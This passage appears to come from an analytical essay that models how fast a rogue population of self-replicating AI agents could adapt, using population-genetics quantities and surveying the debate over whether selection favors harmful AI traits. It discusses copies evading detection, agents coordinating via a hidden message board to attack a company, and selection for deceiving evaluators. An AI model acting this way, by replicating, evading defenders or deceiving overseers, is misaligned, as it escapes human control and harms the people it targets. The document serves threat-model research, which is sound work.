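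This advantage does not appear in the logs. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives its editor one failed task, usually chosen at random. Of 145 edits, 12 repaired the task that had prompted them, while chance would have produced about 16. In controlled experiments, feedback about a failure raised the repair rate, by 20 percentage points for one small model, but repairing the target did not reliably improve results on other questions. Edits by better agents were not measurably better either, which is some evidence against the idea that U rises as a lineage improves. Treating edits as blind mutations is a reasonable approximation for the systems in those logs, though more capable editors may behave differently.

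Agents that share the same weights may also propose the same edits. He describes three different failures, diagnosed in two different parent agents, that led to an identical proposal. If this is common, the supply of different improvements is smaller than NU, and when lineages with the same improvement compete, that improvement survives whichever lineage wins.

### How much an edit helps

A better benchmark score raises the selection coefficient, s, only if it leads to more copies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* predicts that selection will favor copies that evade detection, earn money efficiently or resist interference. Coding benchmarks measure none of these abilities directly.

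Crawley and Tanaka's quantities give a way to convert one into the other. Suppose individuals act separately, and each attempt to add new units succeeds with probability q and adds κ of them. An individual then produces κq new units per interval, and in a population of constant size a generation lasts about 1/(κq) intervals. An edit that raises q by Δq raises the growth rate by κ·Δq per interval, which is

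s = Δq/q

per generation. Raising the success rate from 20% to 22% therefore gives s = 0.1. The formula also implies a limit, since q cannot exceed 1. A lineage that already succeeds 80% of the time can gain at most 0.25 in this way, and further gains would have to come from faster attempts, more copies per success or fewer losses.

In He's data, the real spread is 6.4 points and the average helpful edit adds about 5 points. The agents' best score rose from 20% to 50% during the run. If success at replication rose in proportion to this score, the selection coefficient s would be about 0.25 at the start and 0.1 at the end. No experiment has tested this assumption. In the logs, differences between parents reappeared in their offspring with a slope of 0.65, which supports inheritance.

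Karpathy's 20 changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%, or about 0.5% each. If a population reproduced by training and were limited by computing time, s would be about 0.005. The advantages in Hintze's poor replicator were far larger. The ancestor made 2 exact copies among 24 offspring, the first successful mutant made 12 among 21, and the second made 21 among 25. These steps raised the growth rate by about 1.8 and 0.6 per generation. They are too large for the theory's approximations, which assume small s, and Hintze had designed the replicator to have obvious room for improvement.

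These numbers cannot be used to reliably estimate the tail of very beneficial edits, because the main run in He's data contains only 39 comparisons between parent and child. That tail strongly affects how fast a large population adapts.

Selection for copying can also favor traits other than capability. Another of Hintze's experiments selected a single lineage for copying itself accurately and with little computation. The lineage cut the computation needed per copy more than 20,000-fold. It also lost its attention layer, a central part of modern language models, because it could store the text it had to copy without one. In a rogue population short of chips, an edit that let an agent run on half the hardware might spread faster than one that made it more capable.

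### Generation time

Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes in their laboratory. In their longest chain, three successive copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. A population that could sustain this rate would pass through about 27 generations a day.

Only a population that can reach unused machines could do so. Once those run out, a new copy has to wait for a machine, and if the population stays the same size, each copy leaves one successor on average. A generation then lasts about as long as a copy survives. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for organizations to detect an intruder. If detection were the main cause of loss, a generation would last about 10 days, more than 250 times as long as it takes to make a copy. On rented machines that nobody suspected, a generation could last months.

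Reproduction by retraining is slower. Hintze had Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pretrained language models, generate text to train a new network. With two billion tokens, producing a child took about two days on a professional chip or three on a consumer graphics card. On standard benchmarks, the child beat random guessing by about a third as much as its parent did. Hintze estimates that a child that kept about two thirds of the parent's knowledge would take 10 to 16 days to make, and that one consumer card would need about four and a half years to produce 100 of them. He considers it currently infeasible to evolve a population of good copies this way. A model could also copy its weights and fine-tune the copy by training it a little further, but Hintze did not test this.

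Bacteria mutate mostly when they copy themselves, but an agent can edit itself at any time. The number of improvements per generation is therefore the number of attempts per day, times the generation time in days, times the share of attempts that succeed. At the pace of Karpathy's agent, 350 attempts a day with a 3% success rate, a lineage with 10-day generations would collect about 100 improvements per generation. This assumes that improvements do not run out and that the agent spends all its time looking for them, neither of which is likely. Still, slow copying does not guarantee slow adaptation, and U, which is a probability and so cannot exceed 1, is a poor description of agents that edit themselves often.

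### Sharing between agents

Exchange between lineages can keep a large population close to the linear law, so predicting its speed of adaptation requires knowing how often agents pass improvements to one another. Unauthorized sharing already happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Crawley and Tanaka describe how the agents set up a message board inside OpenAI's systems, shared what they had found and coordinated the attack. OpenAI had started these agents for an evaluation, so the incident involved recruitment and cooperation but not a population that maintained itself.

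A message about a weakness in a particular system helps the agents that read it, but it becomes a heritable improvement only if they store it where their copies will inherit it. Researchers have built systems in which agents do exchange heritable improvements. In Liu and colleagues' system, an agent that failed a task can study how an agent from another lineage handled the same task, then edit its own code to adapt what the other did differently. Adapting the change instead of copying in the other agent's files could avoid some of the incompatibilities that arise when organisms mix genes.

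Their benchmark gains cannot be attributed to sharing alone, because agents in the same system also compared their own runs on several tasks. In simulations, the system beat methods that learn from one failure at a time, but how much comparison helps an editor was an input to the simulation. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a more direct form of exchange, in which the system examines different agents' changes and combines the compatible ones without using task scores to decide which to keep.

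For agents, the counterpart of the mating rate r would be the share that adopt a change from another lineage in a generation. Nobody has measured this share for a population competing for resources, but it could be close to 1 if all agents read a common board. Broadcasting is also faster than mating, because an agent can send a complete improvement to every other agent at once, without waiting for its carriers to multiply, whereas a mating organism passes on a random half of its genes to each offspring. If sharing were that complete, the population would be back to the case of a single controller, with many workers but only one individual for selection to act on.

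Sharing has drawbacks that could keep r low. An agent that runs another agent's code can pick up a harmful edit, or one planted by a defender. Agents that compete for the same machines also have less reason to share than agents in one evaluation.

### Low, middle and high values

The low value of N is the number of copies of the smaller model that $73,000 to $146,000 a month would pay for. The middle value is the size of OpenAI's fleet, and the high value assumes that the population uses 1% of the world's chips. The low value of U assumes that one in a thousand individuals attempts an edit each generation and that 3% of attempts succeed. The middle value assumes that one in ten attempts an edit, with the same success rate, and the high value assumes that every individual attempts one and 20% of attempts succeed.

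In the table, "measured" means that someone observed the value directly, but in a laboratory and not in a rogue population. "Estimated" means that the value was calculated from measurements of something related, and "assumed" means that at least one essential input has not been measured.

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population size, N | 100 (estimated) | 10,000 (assumed) | 2 million (assumed) |
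| Beneficial mutation rate, U | 3 × 10⁻⁵ (assumed) | 3 × 10⁻³ (assumed) | 0.2 (assumed) |
| Selection coefficient, s | 0.005 (estimated) | 0.1 (estimated) | 0.6 (measured, in tiny models) |
| Generation time | 1 hour (measured) | 10 days (estimated) | 100 days (assumed) |
| Share adopting another lineage's change per generation, r | 0 (assumed) | 0.1 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) |

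## Where rogue AI populations fall on the curve

With the middle values from the last table (N = 10,000, U = 0.003 and s = 0.1), a rogue AI population is well inside the interference regime. The ratio of sweep time to waiting time, NU·ln(Ns), is about 207, and interference begins when it nears 1. With the same N and s, the population would be mutation-limited only if U were below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or fewer than one copy in 69,000 gaining a useful edit per generation.

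### The threshold for AI values

The next table gives the population size at which NU·ln(Ns) equals 1, for the low, middle and high values of s.

| Beneficial mutation rate, U | s = 0.005 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 9.3 million | 7.4 million | 6.6 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 151,000 | 108,000 | 92,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3,500 | 1,900 | 1,500 |
| 10⁻² | 280 | 57 | 33 |

At s = 0.1, each hundredfold increase in U lowers the threshold by a factor of 30 to 70. In the first two rows, a 120-fold increase in s lowers it by less than 40%, so uncertainty about s matters little there.

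The bottom row is the least reliable. A new lineage is fairly safe from being lost by chance once it reaches about 1/s copies. For s = 0.005, that is 200 copies, or most of a population of 280. When Ns is close to 1, drift largely determines which lineage spreads, and the threshold means little. With the low values of both N and s, Ns is 0.5 and selection has very little effect.

The formulas also assume that s is small. At s = 0.6, a new mutant's lineage survives with probability s/(1 + s), or 38%, not the 60% that the linear law gives. The wave formula is also unreliable when U is close to s, because it divides by the square of ln(s/U), which falls to zero as U approaches s. That logarithm was 9.9 in the bacterial example but is only 2.3 at U = 0.01 and s = 0.1.

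N and U count almost equally in the threshold, but U is much harder to estimate. Hardware costs and the world's stock of chips limit N. U could be zero if the copies never edit themselves, or 0.2 or more if they edit themselves constantly. At s = 0.1, every population size in the last table, from 100 to 2 million, falls in the interference regime if U is above 0.0043 and is mutation-limited if U is below 4 × 10⁻⁸, so N affects the regime only when U is between those values.

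U also affects speed more than population size does over much of this range. At U = 0.003, growth from 100 copies to 2 million, a 20,000-fold increase, makes adaptation only about ten times faster. In a population of 10,000, a 20,000-fold increase in U, from 10⁻⁵ to 0.2, makes it more than a hundred times faster, although the speed at the upper end is a rough estimate. Population size matters more when copies hardly ever change. At U = 10⁻⁶, growth from 100 to 2 million copies speeds up adaptation almost a thousandfold.

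### Copies that rarely change

The three cases that follow all assume 10,000 copies, s = 0.1 and a generation of 10 days, and differ only in U.

Suppose U is 10⁻⁶, as it would be if one copy in 33,000 tried to edit itself each generation and 3% of attempts helped. NU·ln(Ns) is then 0.07, so the population is mutation-limited. The crossover formula gives a speed of 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ per generation, or one improvement every 1,070 generations (about 29 years).

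With 100,000 copies, the wait falls to 192 generations, or a little over five years. Adaptation is 5.6 times faster than with 10,000 copies. The gain is less than tenfold because 100,000 copies is already close to the threshold of 108,000. Growth from 1,000 to 10,000 copies makes adaptation 9.4 times faster.

### Copies that occasionally edit themselves

At the middle value of U, 0.003, the population forms a traveling wave, with the fittest copies about four improvements ahead of the average. The wave's speed is 8.4 × 10⁻³, or one improvement every 12 generations (about four months).

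Ten times as many copies shorten the wait to 82 days, which makes adaptation 1.4 times as fast. The formula of Rouzine and colleagues gives higher speeds, 1.1 × 10⁻² for the smaller population and 1.4 × 10⁻² for the larger, a ratio of 1.3. With 1,000 copies instead of 10,000, adaptation is still 55% as fast, and the population becomes mutation-limited only below about 130 copies.

These speeds are less certain than the gains because the theory assumes small differences in growth, while the fittest copies outgrow the average by almost 40% per generation. The theory also assumes that every improvement is equally strong, which somewhat understates both the speed and the gain from size.

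The result holds at the low value of U (3 × 10⁻⁵) as well as the middle one. At the low value, growth from 10,000 to 100,000 copies speeds up adaptation only about 1.6 times.

### Copies that constantly redesign themselves

Neither formula for large populations applies at the high value of U, 0.2. The wave formula requires U to be far below s, and here U is twice s. The diffusion formula for frequent small changes requires U to be about 41 times s, or 4.1, but U cannot exceed 1.

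In the long run, even a very large population adapts at most five times as fast as a single copy, if each copy keeps only the edits that help and makes at most one lasting edit per generation. Under these assumptions, the average copy gains at least Us = 0.02 per generation from its own edits, even without selection among copies, and no lineage can gain more than s = 0.1 per generation in the long run.

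Applying the diffusion formula outside its range and adding the 0.02 gives a speed of 0.075 for 10,000 copies and 0.080 for 100,000. Both speeds amount to about one improvement every 13 days, and ten times as many copies adapt only 7% faster. Both speeds fall between the bounds, but they are rough estimates.

No population could keep up this pace for long. If s comes from succeeding more often at adding new copies, a population that starts with a 20% success rate can raise its growth rate by only about 1.6 before it succeeds every time. At constant speed, reaching that limit takes about seven months in this case, five years for the copies that occasionally edit themselves and 470 years for those that rarely change.

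### Growth compared with faster turnover and stronger edits

A population could also adapt faster in calendar time by shortening its generations or by finding stronger improvements. The effect of shorter generations depends on whether copies make a fixed number of edits per generation, as bacteria roughly do, or a fixed number per day. With a fixed number per day, halving the generation time also halves U. The table gives the factor by which each change speeds up adaptation in calendar time.

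| Case | Ten times more copies | Half the generation time, same edits per generation | Half the generation time, same edits per day | Twice the s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely change (U = 10⁻⁶) | 5.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Occasionally edit (U = 0.003) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Constantly redesign (U = 0.2, rough) | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Of these options, having ten times more copies speeds up adaptation the most only when copies rarely change. Otherwise, doubling the strength of improvements helps more than twice as much as growing tenfold.

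Defense might shorten generations, because in a population of constant size a generation lasts about as long as a copy survives. If defenders found copies in five days instead of ten, and the population immediately refilled the machines it lost, its generations would be half as long. It would then adapt up to twice as fast, if its size and its edits per generation stayed the same. This is an inference from the theory, and in practice faster detection would probably also shrink the population.

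If a generation took one hour, the time needed to make a copy in the laboratory, even a population whose copies rarely change would gain an improvement every 45 days. But a population of constant size could keep up this pace only by losing and replacing nearly all its copies every hour.

### Edits that agents design and test

All these figures treat edits as blind mutations that spread only by descent. An agent may instead work out what to change, test the result and keep it only if it helps. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three kinds of evolution after a sudden environmental change. In Darwinian evolution, inherited behavior is fixed, and selection spreads a lineage whose behavior already suits the new environment. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they learn. In agent-directed evolution, each generation also produces several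 variants of itself and keeps the one that an outside evaluator judges best.

In the main example, one individual in 10,000 starts with the best behavior for the new environment. Learning closes 10% of the remaining gap to that behavior per generation, and each variant closes a random share of it, up to half. Imperfect behavior reduces the population's growth, and cutting that loss by 99% takes about 145 generations with selection alone, 22 with learning, 6.2 with one variant per generation and 3.9 with ten. The ranking holds in the long run only if learning closes enough of the gap per generation, here at least 8%.

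Selection alone is slow mainly because the better-adapted lineage has to spread from a tiny share of the population. The rarer it is at the start, the longer this takes, just as a sweep takes longer in a larger population. Learning removes this wait because each lineage improves itself without having to be replaced.

Generating more variants has diminishing returns. If a single variant can close the whole gap, the gain in speed grows with the logarithm of the number of variants. If a variant can close at most half the gap, the gain has an upper limit. In the example, an unlimited number of variants less than doubles the long-run rate achieved with one. So even if all the copies in a rogue population searched together, ten times as many copies would not find improvements ten times as fast.

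From this I would infer — for a rogue population — a flatter curve than the blind-mutation model gives.

Targeted edits raise the beneficial mutation rate U, which lowers the population size at which interference begins. They also keep U high as a lineage improves, so a well-adapted population would not return to the mutation-limited regime, where size matters most. When each copy can reach an improvement by itself, the speed of adaptation depends less on how many copies exist.

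Testing helps only if the test measures the right thing. Lo and Zhao also model an evaluator with the wrong target. Agents keep improving by the evaluator's measure, but their real losses settle at a fixed level, and extra variants only get them there sooner. Selection on actual reproduction eventually corrects the population, but very slowly if the wrong target is close to the right one. A rogue agent that tuned itself on coding benchmarks could therefore accumulate many edits that did not raise its growth rate and so would not count toward U.

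### Copies that propose the same edits

Copies of one model may come up with the same changes, as one case in He's logs suggests. This hardly matters in the wave model in which all improvements are equally beneficial, because only the number of improvements in a lineage counts. It matters when improvements differ in strength, because a larger population then gains partly by finding better ones.

Suppose the strengths of useful edits follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1. With 10,000 copies and U = 0.003, 30 useful edits arise per generation, and if they are independent, the best has an average strength of 0.40. With 100,000 copies, 300 arise and the best averages 0.63. If the model can produce only five different useful edits, the best of them averages 0.23 at either population size.

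By inference, the curve is flatter than usual in large populations of copies that run the same model and have the same notes. In small populations it keeps its usual shape, because the population has to wait for some copy to propose each edit, and more copies shorten the wait. Once the copies regularly propose every edit the model can generate, further growth barely speeds up adaptation. This effect would be weaker if the copies ran different models or had collected different notes.

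### Improvements that reach every copy at once

If copies broadcast proven improvements to one another, useful edits from different copies no longer compete, and none of them disappears because its first carrier happened to be shut down. The speed is then the number of useful edits per generation times their strength, or

v = NUs,

which is proportional to N at every size. For 10,000 copies that occasionally edit themselves, it gives 3 per generation, about 360 times the speed without sharing.

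The growth rate could not rise by 3 per generation for more than a moment, so other limits would take over. The copies would run out of different improvements, the edits would conflict, or testing them all would take too much computing time. This suggests that broadcasting makes the curve steeper until one of these limits applies, which happens early if all the copies propose the same edits.

For copies that rarely change, broadcasting would make adaptation about ten times faster at N = 10,000, mostly by saving edits that would otherwise be lost by chance. It would also raise the gain from growth from 5.6 to 10.

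Partial sharing lies somewhere in between, but the theory of gene exchange does not give its position for these values. Its formulas apply only when the exchange rate r is much higher than s, and the middle values of r and s are both 0.1.

### A theory without random mutation

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) replaces random mutation with design. In the standard model it starts from, a fixed set of genotypes mutate into one another, and a mutation can be reversed. In the new model, the possible programs form an infinite tree. Each program designs its successors with fixed probabilities, and no line of descent returns to an earlier design. A program's fitness is the computing power that people allocate to its descendants, although the mathematics does not depend on who allocates it.

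Without further assumptions, fitness does not have to rise. A program could design a slightly worse successor, which designs a worse one still, and so on toward zero. A program's long-run success is determined by its lineage exponent, the average factor by which its descendants multiply per generation. For example, if a design multiplies by 1.5 per generation but half its successors do not work, its lineage shrinks by a quarter each generation and loses to a plainer design that copies itself faithfully and keeps its numbers constant. Given the failure rate in He's logs, these losses could be large for copies that constantly redesign themselves without keeping backups.

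Harris proves that average fitness reaches its maximum under two conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least a fixed chance η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as its parent and only makes exact copies of itself. Harris calls the second condition η-locking.

For any fitness level a slightly below the maximum, the proof compares locked copies with fitness above a to all other programs. Those locked copies multiply by more than a each generation. The other programs multiply by at most a, because any unlocked program fitter than a keeps losing a share η of its offspring to the locked group. The locked copies above a therefore take over. Since this holds however close a is to the maximum, average fitness approaches the maximum.

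The same argument implies that locked copies eventually make up the whole population, so self-design dies out. Something similar happened in Hintze's experiment, where the surviving populations had lost the ability to mutate. U in the threshold table falls toward zero, but only once the population has nearly run out of possible improvements.

Another result is that if fitness is the sum of real capability and success at deceiving human evaluators, and the two evolve independently, both rise to their maximum. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgment, which would remove the reward for deceiving people but not for gaming the tests. Rogue populations have no such allocation, but by analogy, selection would favor evading detection as well as real capability.

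The theory predicts where a population ends up but not how fast it gets there. Harris tracks shares of an effectively infinite population, in which no lineage dies out by chance, so the model does not include population size, N. It also leaves out communication between AIs and the merging of code from different lineages, the two processes most likely to make the curve steeper.

### Would selection favor harmful traits?

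Debate about AI evolution has mostly concerned its direction rather than its speed. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection because they vary, pass on their features and differ in how widely they spread. Competition between companies and between militaries would then favor agents with fewer scruples. An agent that only avoids getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it, so it tends to do better. Hendrycks expects that over time the most successful agents will be deceptive and power-seeking, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

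Part of his argument is that AIs could modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour, so that millions or billions of generations could pass in a human lifetime. In the terms used here, most of those modifications are edits, not generations. A population with 10-day generations would go through about 2,900 in 80 years. Edits made between copying events can still improve a lineage quickly, as in the case of constant redesign, but selection among lineages is limited by how fast some copies replace others.

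Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Hendrycks's conditions are minimal and that dog breeding also meets them. Breeders have made many dogs docile by choosing which ones reproduce, and people likewise decide which AI systems to develop and release. Selection under human control doesn't have to produce selfishness, but it isn't always safe, since some breeders select for aggression.

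They also argue that AI evolution differs in kind from biological evolution. Designers understand some of the effects of a change before they make it, and new systems can differ greatly from old ones. They argue that natural selection also weakens as developers share improvements across lineages and the lineages mix. This sharing is the case of broadcasting. It weakens the argument that selection would shape the population's traits, but the population could still improve quickly.

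On rogue populations, the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs that escaped human control and competed to reproduce could be a grave danger. They call this going feral, after domestic animals that return to the wild. But they add that intelligent agents might plan their own evolution, so selection might not be blind even then. Whether selection would be blind depends largely on how the effects of the edits agents choose compare with the effects of survival, since agents cannot decide which of their copies defenders will find.

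Müller, Steels and Szathmáry took a more worried view in *Evolvable AI* (April 2026). They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without that control. According to HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, they stress that AI systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design without waiting for random mutations. They want centralized and absolute human control over the reproduction of AI systems.

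Boudry answered in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He accepts the distinction, which resembles his own between domestication and blind evolution, and agrees that the debate needs more evolutionary thinking. His objection is that AI is further from the ecosystem scenario than Müller and colleagues suggest. The journal PNAS, which had published their paper, later printed a commentary by him with a short reply from them, as Boudry reports in *What Does AI Want?*

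Selection could also favor helpful behavior. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model AI lineages whose members share weights and infrastructure and so can fail together. If people preferentially restore the systems that have helped them, helpfulness works as insurance against these failures, and selection can favor it even though it slows reproduction in normal times. The advantage disappears if people cannot tell helpful systems from others accurately enough, or if the AI lineages become good enough at restoring themselves.

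A rogue population would probably lack this insurance, since nobody would have reason to restore the population. If one security patch or one flaw in a shared model could shut down most of its copies at once, repeated population crashes would reduce its effective size. That would slow adaptation almost in proportion to the drop in effective size if copies rarely change, but would have little effect if copies often edit themselves, unless the crashes left only a few dozen survivors.
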